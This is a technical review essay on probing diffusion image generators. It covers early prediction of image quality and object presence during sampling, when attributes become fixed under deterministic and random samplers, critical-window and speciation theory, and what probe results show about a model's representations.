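Cross-attention maps worked much better than self-attention maps (0.76 against 0.61), so the link between words and regions seems to matter more than the layout alone. Limiting the probe to the maps for certain kinds of word, such as nouns and adjectives, lowered accuracy by about 10%. Probes trained to predict other scores did about as well on FLUX, with correlations of 0.74 for an aesthetic score and 0.77 for CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text. A probe trained only on FLUX still reached 0.70 on SDXL. In a user study, the probe's predictions matched people's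 preferences between 76% and 84% of the time according to the results table, though the accompanying text gives 74%.

### Probe-Select: quality scores from activations

Guo and colleagues report a far higher correlation at the same point in the run. Their method, Probe-Select, predicts quality scores from the denoiser's activations 20% of the way through sampling. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with ImageReward on all four generators they tested (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, and FLUX). For BLIP-ITM, the text-matching score, the correlation was 0.98. Correlations were lower for PickScore, a model of human preferences (0.79 to 0.86), and for an aesthetic score (0.65 to 0.70).

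The probe takes the output of a single block, such as block 28 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Guo and colleagues resize the activations to a 48×48 grid and use principal component analysis to reduce each position to 48 values. A small network with convolutional and attention layers turns this grid into one vector, $u$. According to the paper's supplement, probes for scores that depend on the text also receive an embedding of the prompt, which the final layers combine with $u$ to predict the score.

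The team made 500,000 pictures with each generator, using five seeds for each of 100,000 MS-COCO captions. They trained on 90% of them, validated on the rest, and tested on pictures made from MS-COCO's validation captions, again with five seeds each.

Training combines two losses. The first is about ranking:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\hat y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j:\,y_j+\alpha<y_i}\exp(\hat y_j/\tau)}$$

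Here $B$ is the number of pictures in a training batch, $y_i$ is a picture's real score and $\hat y_i$ is its predicted score. The sum in the denominator covers every picture in the batch whose real score is more than a margin $\alpha$ below $y_i$. The loss falls when the probe predicts a higher score for picture $i$ than for those pictures, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences between predictions.

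The second loss ties $u$ to the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,e_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(u_i,e_j)/\tau)}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$'s prompt. It falls when $u_i$ is closer to its own prompt than to the other prompts in the batch. This loss has a weight of 10 in the total, and it turned out to be essential. Guo and colleagues found that without it the correlation with ImageReward on FLUX dropped from 0.99 to 0.66.

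Both losses compare pictures across the whole batch, not just among the five seeds of one caption. In a shuffled batch of several hundred pictures, nearly all of these comparisons are between pictures with different captions.

### What early selection costs

With a good early score, a user can start $N$ seeds, stop them all at a fraction $\eta$ of the run, and finish only the best $K$. As a share of the cost of finishing all $N$, Guo and colleagues put the cost at

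$$\eta + (1-\eta)\frac{K}{N}$$

Checking five seeds at 20% of sampling and finishing only one takes $0.2 + 0.8\times\tfrac15 = 0.36$ of the compute needed to finish all five. This is the basis for the claimed 64% saving, which is correct for someone who would otherwise have finished all five. But 0.36 of five runs is 1.8 runs, so someone who would otherwise have made one picture uses 80% more compute.

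The timings from Cui and colleagues fit the same formula. Generating ten full pictures took 147 seconds, or 14.7 seconds each. Starting ten seeds and finishing only the one with the best prediction took 42.6 seconds. That is 3.45 times faster than finishing all ten, but 2.9 times as long as generating a single picture. Each prediction takes the probe about 0.05 seconds, so nearly all the extra time goes into the nine runs that stop at step 5.

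For one finished picture, the total is $0.2N + 0.8$ runs. On FLUX, Guo and colleagues found that the average ImageReward of the chosen picture was about 1.36 with ten seeds, which takes 2.8 runs, and about 1.45 with a hundred, which takes 20.8. Stopping bad seeds at several points would distribute the computation differently. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* does this, starting with many seeds and dropping them aggressively as the run proceeds.

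### Ranking prompts and ranking seeds

A correlation of 0.76 across thousands of pictures doesn't show whether the probe can choose between seeds for the same prompt, because most of those pictures come from different prompts, and some prompts are easier than others. Among the examples from Cui and colleagues, the probe gave 1.46 to "A young woman sitting cross legged on an apartment sofa" and 0.31 to "Large pink circles with beads going through them". A person could probably guess from the captions alone which would score higher.

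The omission data confirm that prompts differ a lot in difficulty. Betti and colleagues found that 27% to 31% of four-object pictures were complete, depending on the model. If every prompt had that same chance, at least one of 11 seeds would produce a complete picture for about 97% of prompts, but the actual figure was only 79.87%.

To see how much this can add to a correlation, write a picture's score as

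$$y = \mu + a + e$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a$ is how much better or worse the prompt usually does, and $e$ is the luck of the seed. The best possible prompt-only baseline predicts $\mu + a$. Its correlation with the score is the standard deviation of $a$ divided by the standard deviation of $y$, which is the square root of the share of variance that lies between prompts. If that share is 70%, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$. This is higher than any of the correlations for Diffusion Probe, yet this baseline gives every seed of a prompt the same score, so it can't rank seeds at all.

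The 70% is only an illustration, since neither team reports the real share. A perfect prompt-only predictor would do as well as Diffusion Probe if about half of the variance in the test set lay between prompts. At step 5, the probe's Pearson correlations with ImageReward were 0.72 for SDXL, 0.75 for FLUX and 0.68 for Qwen-Image, which when squared give 52%, 56% and 46% of the variance.

Cui and colleagues also use the probe to decide when a language model should rewrite a prompt. Ranking prompts is enough for this, because the probe only has to recognise those likely to produce poor images. But someone who has settled on a prompt and wants the best image from it needs a probe that can rank seeds.

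The gain from choosing a seed measures that ability directly. Within one prompt, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores over seeds, and $r$ the correlation between predicted and actual scores. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the highest of $N$ predictions lies on average $m$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m$ is 1.16 for $N=5$ and 1.54 for $N=10$. The actual score of that seed is only $r$ times as far above its own mean, so

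$$\text{average gain} \approx r \times \sigma \times m$$

When Diffusion Probe chose among ten seeds, the average ImageReward on FLUX rose from 1.02 to 1.06, which implies that $r\times\sigma$ is about 0.03. On SDXL, the average rose from 0.71 to 0.82, which implies about 0.07. These small values could mean that the probe ranks seeds poorly (low $r$) or that the seeds hardly differ in quality (low $\sigma$). The average score of the best of the ten seeds would distinguish the two, because it would be about $1.54\sigma$ above the mean, but Cui and colleagues don't report it.

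A simpler method is to finish three pictures and keep the one with the highest ImageReward, which takes about as long as starting ten seeds and finishing one (2.8 runs). The best of three is on average $0.85\sigma$ above the mean. The probe's choice from ten is on average $1.54r\sigma$ above it, where $r$ is the probe's correlation with ImageReward within a prompt, so the probe does better only if $r$ is above about 0.55. A probe with a correlation of 0.76 over all pictures can still have an $r$ well below 0.55.

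### Three different results for FLUX

Probe-Select's gains are much larger than Diffusion Probe's. The table below compares them using the same generator, type of caption and score.

| Experiment on FLUX | Seeds | ImageReward without selection | With selection | Implied $r\times\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 10 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| Guo and colleagues, main results | 5 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.75 |
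| Guo and colleagues, varying the number of seeds | 10 | about 0.95 | about 1.36 | 0.27 |

The two results from Guo and colleagues are inconsistent. Choosing from five seeds gave a score of 1.79 in the main results, but choosing from ten gave 1.36 in the second experiment, when more seeds should give a better picture. The score in the second experiment rose as the team added seeds, so the best of five there would presumably have been below 1.36. Both experiments use ImageReward predictions at 20% progress on FLUX with MS-COCO captions. The second used 1,000 captions, but a different sample of captions is unlikely to explain such a large gap when the averages without selection are almost the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

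It is also unclear whether a score of 1.79 was within reach. If scores are normally distributed, the main result requires $\sigma$ to be at least 0.75, since $r$ can't be above 1. Without that assumption, $\sigma$ must still be at least 0.65, because the best of five independent seeds can't average more than $1.33\sigma$ above the mean. That is possible if ImageReward varies a lot between seeds of the same prompt. Reporting the average score of the best of the five would check this directly. Guo and colleagues must have the data, since they finished and scored all five pictures to get their average of 0.92. If the best of five averages 1.8, the probe is almost perfect, but an average below 1.79 would mean there is a mistake somewhere.

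The role of the prompt is uncertain too. According to the instructions published with Guo and colleagues' code, the probe's prompt embedding comes from ImageReward, the same model that will score the picture. This should make it easier for the probe to predict how well a prompt usually scores. The drop to 0.66 without the alignment loss also suggests that information about the prompt accounts for much of the correlation.

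Guo and colleagues applied a probe trained on Stable Diffusion 2, a U-Net, to FLUX, a transformer with quite different activations. The probe reached 0.96. The prompt embedding is the part of the input that stays the same, which would help explain the result. Alternatively, the main components of the activations may show a similar layout of the picture in both networks. Running the probe with the right prompt but activations from the wrong picture would show how much the activations contribute.

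But the prompt can't explain the gains from selection, because all five candidates share it. Unless the reported gains are wrong, Probe-Select does get information about the seed from the activations. Its gains on other sets of prompts were smaller but still substantial, with ImageReward rising from 1.08 to 1.55 on DrawBench and from 1.12 to 1.38 on HPD.

If seeds vary as much as either result from Guo and colleagues implies, Diffusion Probe can barely rank them. The lower result implies that $\sigma$ is at least 0.27, which would make Diffusion Probe's $r$ on FLUX at most about 0.1. Activations may contain more usable information about the seed than attention maps do, but the two teams also used different training sets (500,000 pictures for each generator versus 15,000 captions) and different losses, and neither tried the other's input.

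The published code doesn't settle these questions. The instructions explain how to make the data, train a probe and use it to pick pictures, but they mention only one trained probe, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and give no command for reproducing either FLUX result. Neither team reports the correlation between predicted and actual scores across different seeds for the same prompt.

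## When an attribute becomes predictable

The earliest predictions described so far come 2% of the way through a run for the rough positions of objects, 10% for missing objects, and 20% for quality scores. These are the points at which a probe worked, and each outcome may have been settled long before then.

### Fixed, readable, changeable

In the red bicycle example, whether the bicycle appears is fixed at a given step if the outcome would be the same however the run continued from there. It is readable if a simple probe can predict it from the state at that step, and changeable if an edit to that state can still add or remove the bicycle.

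With a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, the prompt and the seed fix the whole image before the first denoiser call. Nothing further gets settled during the run, and what grows is how easily the outcome can be read. A random sampler adds noise at every step, so part of the outcome stays open, and no probe can predict the effect of noise that the sampler hasn't drawn yet. (On a computer the later noise usually comes from the seed too, but a probe that reads the latent doesn't see it.)

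A fixed attribute may still be changeable, because "fixed" only describes what happens if nobody interferes.

### A picture with one value

The difference between the two samplers is easiest to see when the finished "image" is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal chance. By the noising formula, the noisy value $x$ is normally distributed around $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ if the final value is +1 and around $-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ if it is −1, with variance $1-\bar\alpha$ either way. The odds in favour of +1 are the ratio of the two densities:

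$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-(x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha})^2/2(1-\bar\alpha)\big)}{\exp\!\big(-(x+\sqrt{\bar\alpha})^2/2(1-\bar\alpha)\big)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x}{1-\bar\alpha}\right)$$

If $p$ is the chance of +1, the clean-image estimate is the average $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$, which works out as

$$\hat{x}_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x}{1-\bar\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose the current value is 0.5. At $\bar\alpha=0.05$, the chance of +1 is about 0.56 and the estimate is 0.12. At $\bar\alpha=0.5$, with the same current value, the chance is 0.80 and the estimate is 0.61. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, sampling reaches these two noise levels about 46% and 74% of the way through.

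With a random sampler, those chances are how often each outcome occurs. If we make 100 copies of the value 0.5 at $\bar\alpha=0.05$ and finish each with its own noise, about 56 end at +1. The best possible predictor guesses that the final value will have the same sign as $x$. Over all values of $x$, it is right 59% of the time at $\bar\alpha=0.05$ and 84% at $\bar\alpha=0.5$.

Now use DDIM, the deterministic sampler. Write $\bar\alpha'$ for the next, less noisy level. Substituting the noise estimate into the DDIM step gives

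$$x_{\text{next}} = r\,x+\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha'}-r\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\big)\,\hat{x}_0,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha'}{1-\bar\alpha}}$$

Since $\bar\alpha'$ is larger than $\bar\alpha$, $r$ is below 1 and the coefficient of $\hat{x}_0$ is positive. The estimate $\hat{x}_0$ always has the same sign as $x$, so a positive value stays positive at every step. Near the end of the run, $1-\bar\alpha$ is tiny and the tanh is almost exactly 1, so every positive starting value ends at +1. The sign of the initial noise therefore predicts the result perfectly.

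So the outcome can already be certain when the estimate is 0.12, because the estimate is an average. The example also shows why a probe's accuracy means little unless we know the sampler. At $\bar\alpha=0.05$, 59% is the best possible accuracy with a random sampler but a poor one with DDIM.

### Splitting a run partway through

With a random sampler, one can test directly whether an attribute is fixed by stopping the run, copying the state, and finishing each copy with different noise. In the face experiment mentioned earlier, Ho and colleagues split a run after 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Copies made at the start became clearly different faces, while those made at 25% or later shared gender, hair colour, eyewear, pose and facial expression. At 25%, the image's coefficient is only about 0.06 and a viewer would see pure noise.

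In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) measured which steps produce a given feature, so that they could trace generated images back to training images. At each step, they completed many copies of the partly generated image and counted how many had the feature. For one picture of a horse, from a model trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the share of copies that showed a horse rose steeply between 35% and 50% of the way through generation. They report the same kind of narrow rise in Stable Diffusion v2.

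Compression measurements by Ho and colleagues suggest why the horse couldn't have been settled much earlier. They calculated how many bits of information about a CIFAR-10 picture have accumulated at each stage. Over the picture's 3,072 values, the total is at most about 0.4 bits at 20% progress, 2.5 at 30%, 9 at 40% and 22 at 50%. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits, so at 20% a noisy CIFAR-10 picture doesn't contain enough information to identify its class reliably.

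Splitting says nothing about a deterministic sampler, since all the copies come out identical.

### Critical windows

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, give a theory of these narrow intervals. They use a slightly different test, which also works with deterministic samplers. They add noise to a finished picture up to some level, remove the noise, and check whether a feature survived.

They model images as clusters, with similar pictures close together. Adding noise shrinks the distance between two clusters by the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ while the spread of the noise approaches 1. Two clusters a distance $D$ apart therefore blur into one when

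$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,D\approx 1$$

Large differences survive more noise than small ones, so sampling settles them first. One of Li and Chen's synthetic examples has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. If a point from the −14,900 cluster is given a little noise and then denoised, it returns to that cluster. With more noise, it may end up at −15,100 instead, but it stays on the negative side. Only with a great deal of noise can it end up in any of the four. Sampling starts with heavy noise and gradually removes it, so it settles the side first and then the cluster within that side.

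Li and Chen prove bounds on these noise levels that depend mainly on the logarithms of the largest distance within a group and the smallest distance between that group and everything else. If the second distance is much larger than the first, there is a range of noise levels at which the group is determined but the choice within it is not yet determined. The proof assumes a perfect denoiser and well-separated groups. Li and Chen acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover attributes that vary continuously, such as the exact shade of a car.

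Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues work with methods from statistical physics and get a sharper but less rigorous prediction. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call the moment when a run commits to one of the main classes "speciation". Let $\Lambda$ be the variance of the data along the direction in which it varies most. Speciation should happen when

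$$\bar\alpha\,\Lambda = 1$$

which is when the noise becomes as large as the main difference between classes.

They tested this by splitting runs in two on five image datasets, each limited to two classes, and measuring how often both copies ended in the same class. That share rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted point in every dataset. Image size also had a strong effect. For pandas and seashores, $\Lambda$ was 3.05 at 16×16 pixels and 12.11 at 32×32, so four times as many pixels gave four times the variance. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this would move speciation from about 67% of the way through to about 50%. For the LSUN scenes, which have as many values as a 64×64 colour picture, it would come at 36%. Because of the averaging described earlier, a difference spread over many pixels can be detected through more noise. This probably helps explain why the 256×256 faces of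 Ho and colleagues had so much in common after a split at 25%.

(Biroli and colleagues also describe a later transition, "collapse", in which the run heads for one particular training image. It occurs when a model has memorised its training data.)

Something similar happens even with the single number that ends at ±1. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) describes an analysis by Albrychiewicz and colleagues in which speciation occurs when the equation $u=\kappa\tanh(u)$ gains nonzero solutions, which requires $\kappa>1$. The paper itself uses a more general criterion. For this number, a random sampler has $\kappa=2\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha^2)$, which passes 1 at $\bar\alpha\approx0.41$. Before that, the sampler pulls the value towards zero on average, and the fresh noise easily carries it across zero. Afterwards, the sampler pushes the value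 away from zero, to one side or the other.

Biroli and colleagues argue that their criteria also hold for deterministic samplers, because deterministic and stochastic samplers pass through the same distribution of noisy images. With a deterministic sampler, however, each run's class is fixed from the start, and speciation is when runs heading for different classes move apart. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages in models that work on discrete symbols instead of continuous values.

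### Class and detail

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, found a less neat order than the coarse-to-fine one these theories suggest. They added noise to ImageNet photographs, removed it with a 256×256 diffusion model that takes no prompt, and compared the activations that the original and new pictures produced in the layers of an image classifier. Activations in the final layer, which identifies the class, changed abruptly when the noise reached about half of the full schedule. Activations in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, changed gradually throughout.

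Once the class had changed, the early layers were the most similar. In one example, a leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots, and in another, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues therefore dispute Ho and colleagues' claim that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. They attribute this to images being structured like a tree, in which a class determines parts and the parts determine smaller parts. In a mathematical model of such data, the chance of recovering the class drops suddenly at one noise level, while small parts are lost gradually and can be reused in a picture of something else.

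*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a related experiment, scored with CLIP, on 344 starting images. The changes were correlated across the whole picture when the noise reached 60% to 70% of the schedule, which is 30% to 40% of the way through sampling. The paper takes this to be the point where the class changes, somewhat earlier than Sclocchi and colleagues place it.

Details therefore become predictable at different times. A patch of texture may be partly settled before anyone can predict which object it will belong to.

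### Tests on text-to-image models

All of that evidence comes from models without prompts, except for two small tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Li and Chen, who ran those tests, call them preliminary.

In the first, they generated 250 pictures of a brightly coloured car on an empty street, using 500 steps. They added noise, removed it, and had CLIP label the background, the car's size and the strength of its colour. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25% between noise steps 480 and 490, which is 2% to 4% of the way through sampling. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between 2% and 6%, and most of the drop for colour strength came between 6% and 10%.

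The second test used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians. CLIP's label of male or female stayed the same in over 80% of cases at noise step 80, but in only about half at step 84. If the full schedule had 100 steps, as the description suggests, gender was settled between 16% and 20% of the way through denoising.

These windows are much earlier than those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The argument about $\Lambda$ implies that larger images should settle sooner. The prompt also rules out most alternatives in advance, and the noise schedules differ. We can't tell how much each factor matters, or whether other prompts would give the same times, because the results come from only two prompts and rely on labels from CLIP.

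Li and Chen expect their test to put the windows at somewhat lower noise levels than splitting a run would, because the added noise can itself change a feature. But for a perfect model with a random sampler, the two tests should agree on average, because both compare two pictures that are independent completions of the same noisy state.

A layout can be stable against ordinary sampling noise, which is neither strong nor aimed at a particular result, and still change under an edit that is both. The background can therefore be settled by 4% of the run even though Tinaz and colleagues could confine an object to a chosen quarter of the frame with edits in the first 40%, and Chen and colleagues could move one with edits in the first third.

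A weaker intervention may achieve very little. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) tested reward guidance, which adjusts each sampling step to raise a score, on FLUX.1-dev. For a picture of a roadside diner, the score came from a vision-language model asked whether a neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Guidance raised the score without rendering the word properly, and it worked much better to generate several pictures from different seeds and keep the best one. A second prompt, about a station display, gave the same pattern. The paper concludes that the initial seed matters a great deal for which kind of picture comes out. However, it tested only two prompts and one family of guidance methods, and Tinaz and colleagues' edits show that stronger interventions can do more.

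Whether an attribute can still be changed depends on the edit. In the extreme case, someone could replace the whole latent just before the last step and get any picture. How late a given kind of edit still works also depends on the attribute, as Tinaz and colleagues found with layout and style.

### Reading a digit from the noise

If a deterministic sampler fixes everything at the start, a probe should in principle be able to predict the result from the initial noise alone. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Structure Emergence in Diffusion Models via Confidence-Based Filtering*, tested this with a DDIM model of MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The model takes no prompt, so a probe can't use one to predict the digit.

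The researchers sampled 70,000 seeds, generated a digit from each, and labeled it with a classifier. They kept 35,160 seeds to balance the digits, and sorted these into ten levels by the classifier's confidence, measured as the gap between its scores for the two most likely digits. Then they trained small three-layer networks to predict the digit from the initial noise.

A network trained and tested on seeds of all confidence levels predicted the digit correctly 20.31% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training and testing only on high-confidence seeds raised accuracy to 53.42%. The pattern disappeared when DDIM was replaced with a sampler that adds random noise during generation, as expected if that later noise helps determine the digit.

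The digit was completely fixed in every DDIM run, and yet a small network could usually not read it. That is about as clear a demonstration of the difference between fixed and readable as one could ask for. The 20% isn't a ceiling, though. A network that copied all the denoiser's calculations would score 100%, and something between the two might do quite well, especially with more seeds to learn from. (Labelled seeds cost only computing time.)

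The 53% also needs careful interpretation, because Wei and colleagues used the finished digits to choose the high-confidence seeds. To avoid this, they trained another network to predict the classifier's scores from the noise, which gives both a digit and a confidence. On 5,100 new seeds, the network was more accurate when its predicted confidence was higher, so it can identify some readable seeds in advance. But most seeds fell in the low-confidence range, where it was least accurate.

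The paper reports that a linear classifier identifies the digit for 91.91% of held-out seeds at the highest confidence level and 65.63% at the lowest, but these figures look wrong. They are hard to reconcile with 53% and 20%, particularly since the appendix reports that linear classifiers and small networks performed almost identically. The high scores may come from the training seeds, because each level has only about 3,500 seeds with 784 values each, and a linear classifier can fit many of its training labels by chance with so few seeds.

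### The earliest predictions so far

The table lists the earliest point at which each attribute has been predicted in the work covered here.

| Attribute | Sampling progress | Generator | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit | 0% | MNIST model, DDIM | 20% correct, or 53% for high-confidence seeds | Wei and colleagues |
| Rough position of named objects | 2% | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | mean IoU 0.26 | Tinaz and colleagues |
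| Missing objects | 10% | Stable Diffusion 2 | 50% of missing objects caught, 90% of present ones passed | Betti and colleagues |
| Outline of the main object | 13% | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | one example (Dice 0.84 across the test set at 33%) | Chen and colleagues |
| ImageReward score | 20% | SDXL, FLUX, Qwen-Image | correlation 0.69 to 0.76 | Cui and colleagues |
| Match between picture and text | 20% | Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, FLUX | correlation 0.98 | Guo and colleagues |
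| Aesthetic score | 20% | Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, FLUX | correlation 0.65 to 0.70 | Guo and colleagues |
| Depth | 33% | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | error 0.53, against 0.47 at the end | Chen and colleagues |

*From Pixels to Pictures* puts depth earlier, at 20%, along with shading.

The order of the rows may not match the order in which attributes become fixed during generation. Quality scores appear at 20% because both teams placed their probes there. Depth appears late because its accuracy levels off at 33%, though a rougher reading was possible earlier. The results also use different measures, and the prompt may explain part of the success in every row except the first.

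A fair comparison of attributes would need one generator and one sampler, probes of the same size trained for every attribute at every step, and accuracy reported across different seeds of the same prompt. Continuing each run several times from the same intermediate step with a stochastic sampler would show how much of each attribute was already fixed at that step.

### Models with one to four steps

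Developers often distil a diffusion model into a faster one, such as SDXL Turbo, that needs only one to four steps. None of the timing tests above used a distilled model, but the way these models work has some consequences for timing.

With four steps, the earliest reading after a complete denoiser call comes at 25% of sampling. With one step, it comes at 100%, so sampling progress is no longer a useful scale. An earlier prediction has to come from the initial noise or from activations partway through the single call, and "early" then refers to layers instead of steps. The sparse features that Surkov and colleagues found in one-step SDXL Turbo show that these activations contain usable information, and their edits show that the picture can still be changed during that call.

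In a few-step model such as the four-step SDXL described earlier, the first clean-image estimate has to be much closer to a complete picture than in an ordinary diffusion model. In a one-step model, that estimate is the final image. If the sampler adds fresh noise between steps, part of the picture remains undetermined until the last noise is added, as it does when there are many steps.

Checking early also saves less compute when a model takes few steps. By Guo and colleagues' formula, checking five seeds after the first of four steps and finishing one takes $0.25+0.75\times\tfrac15=0.40$ of the compute needed to finish all five, compared with 0.36 for a check 20% of the way through a long run. With a one-step model, a check after the denoiser call saves only the decoder pass, although that pass is now a much larger share of the total compute. To save the whole denoiser call, a probe would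 have to work from the seed alone, and the MNIST results suggest that this is hard even for handwritten digits.

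## What a successful prediction shows about the model

Wei and colleagues could sometimes tell from pure noise which digit a model would draw. The noise came from a random number generator, so nobody would say that it represents digits. It predicts the digit only because the model turns each array of noise into one particular picture. Predictions from activations need similar caution, because they can support claims of very different strength:

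1. The activations contain information about an attribute of the picture.
2. They contain it in a simple form.
3. The model computed the attribute and did not merely receive it.
4. The model uses the attribute to make the picture.
5. The model represents the attribute as people do.

### The evidence each claim needs

To show that information is present, a probe only has to beat guessing on new pictures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this as mutual information. For an attribute $T$ and activations $R$,

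$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone reads the activations, $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards, and $H_q$ is the probe's average loss in the same units. No probe's loss can fall below $H(T\mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower limit on the information, and a probe with a lower loss gives a higher limit. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the strongest probe available.

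They worked on language models, and compared BERT's activations with a control that saw only the word itself, without its sentence. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. The equivalent control for a picture is the prompt $P$, and the quantity to measure is $I(T;R\mid P)$, the information that the activations add once the prompt is known. Gains from choosing among seeds isolate this quantity, but correlations across many prompts don't. If the gains that Guo and colleagues report are right, $I(T;R\mid P)$ is well above zero for quality scores.

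Even so, finding information in a model does not show that the model represents it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any system that represents it.

Showing that the model stores information in a simple form requires a small probe, usually a linear one, that does much better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Chen and colleagues' depth readings meet this standard. Konovalova and colleagues' readings don't, because their probes have 8 to 10 million weights and can do a lot of computation themselves. If a linear probe fails, the model may still hold the information in a non-linear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes language-model research in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

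Comparing linear probes on the denoiser's inputs and activations helps show whether the model computed an attribute or just received it. Activations contain no information that the inputs lack, but the layers can make that information easier to read. If a probe fails on the inputs and succeeds on the activations, the layers in between made the attribute linearly readable. The denoiser with random weights is also a useful control. Probes on its activations have a much larger depth error, which shows that training produced the readable depth.

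Evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads has to come from interventions. The edits by Chen and colleagues and by Tinaz and colleagues provide some for layout, although both methods could push the activations far from their normal values. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes a complementary test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from a language model's activations and checked whether the model got worse at its task. Removing a property that a probe could read accurately did not always cause a large drop in performance. Chen and colleagues shifted the depth information but didn't remove it, so we don't know whether Stable Diffusion's pictures would lose their perspective without it.

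Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can get the property wrong. Harding includes the last condition, which philosophers often require, because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes.

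That condition is hard to apply to an image generator. Harding discusses properties of an input, such as whether "waltzes" is a noun in a given sentence, and the sentence determines the correct answer. At step 5, the finished picture does not exist yet. If the activations place a chair near the viewer and the finished chair is far away, the activations could have been a wrong forecast or an instruction that the later steps failed to carry out. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system succeed at a narrow task.

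The claim that a model represents depth as people do is stronger still. People know that a table continues behind the vase standing on it, whereas a depth map gives only the distance of the visible surface at each pixel. Even a perfect depth probe therefore wouldn't show whether the model represents the hidden part of the table. Testing the claim also requires human judgements, which MiDaS can't provide.

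### Human ratings of a thousand nouns

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) used human judgements. The prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear". People had rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, including whether the thing is dangerous, lightweight or made of metal.

The team generated 50 pictures of each noun, with 50 steps per picture. They recorded the layers of the CLIP text encoder and, at every step, the U-Net's bottleneck and output. They fitted ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, to 800 nouns and tested them on the other 200, repeating this until every noun had been in a test set.

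On the final latent, 99.74% of the probes did significantly better than chance, which matches all but three of 1,145 (229 attributes, five test sets each). Yet the average error was lowest at the text encoder's last layer, higher at the bottleneck, and highest at the U-Net's output. At the bottleneck, it hardly changed over the 50 steps. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the human-like understanding comes from CLIP and that the diffusion process acts as a visual decoder for it.

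The 99.74% is less impressive than it sounds because a weak correlation can pass the significance test. The test shuffles the human ratings and checks how often the shuffled ratings fit the predictions better than the real ones do. Shuffling doesn't change the spread of the ratings or the predictions, so the test only checks whether the two correlate. With 200 test nouns, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough to pass at the 5% level, and that explains less than 2% of the variance. If the test shuffled single pictures instead of whole nouns, a correlation of 0.02 would have been enough.

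The comparison between stages has a deeper problem. The ratings belong to the noun, and the seed has nothing to do with the noun. Whatever the latent contains about a rating must therefore have come through the text encoding:

$$I(\text{rating};\text{latent}) \le I(\text{rating};\text{text encoding})$$

However much the denoiser had learned, it could not provide more information about the rating in this comparison than the text encoder. The prompt completely determines the rating, so $I(T;R\mid P)$ is exactly zero for every attribute in the study.

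The regressions can compare how easily a linear probe extracts the ratings. The text encoder's layers illustrate how this differs from the amount of information present. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) applies the same inequality to show that an encoder's earlier layers contain at least as much information about the prompt as its last. Braunstein and colleagues nevertheless got their lowest error from the last layer, so the ratings must be easier to extract there.

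The denoiser could have made the ratings even easier to extract, but in this experiment it didn't. That is a real finding, but the test was harder for the latent than for the text encoding. The text encoding is identical for all 50 pictures of a bear, while the bear's position in the latent can change from picture to picture, and these probes use separate weights for each position. The depth probes of Chen and colleagues use the same weights everywhere, so moving an object doesn't disrupt their predictions.

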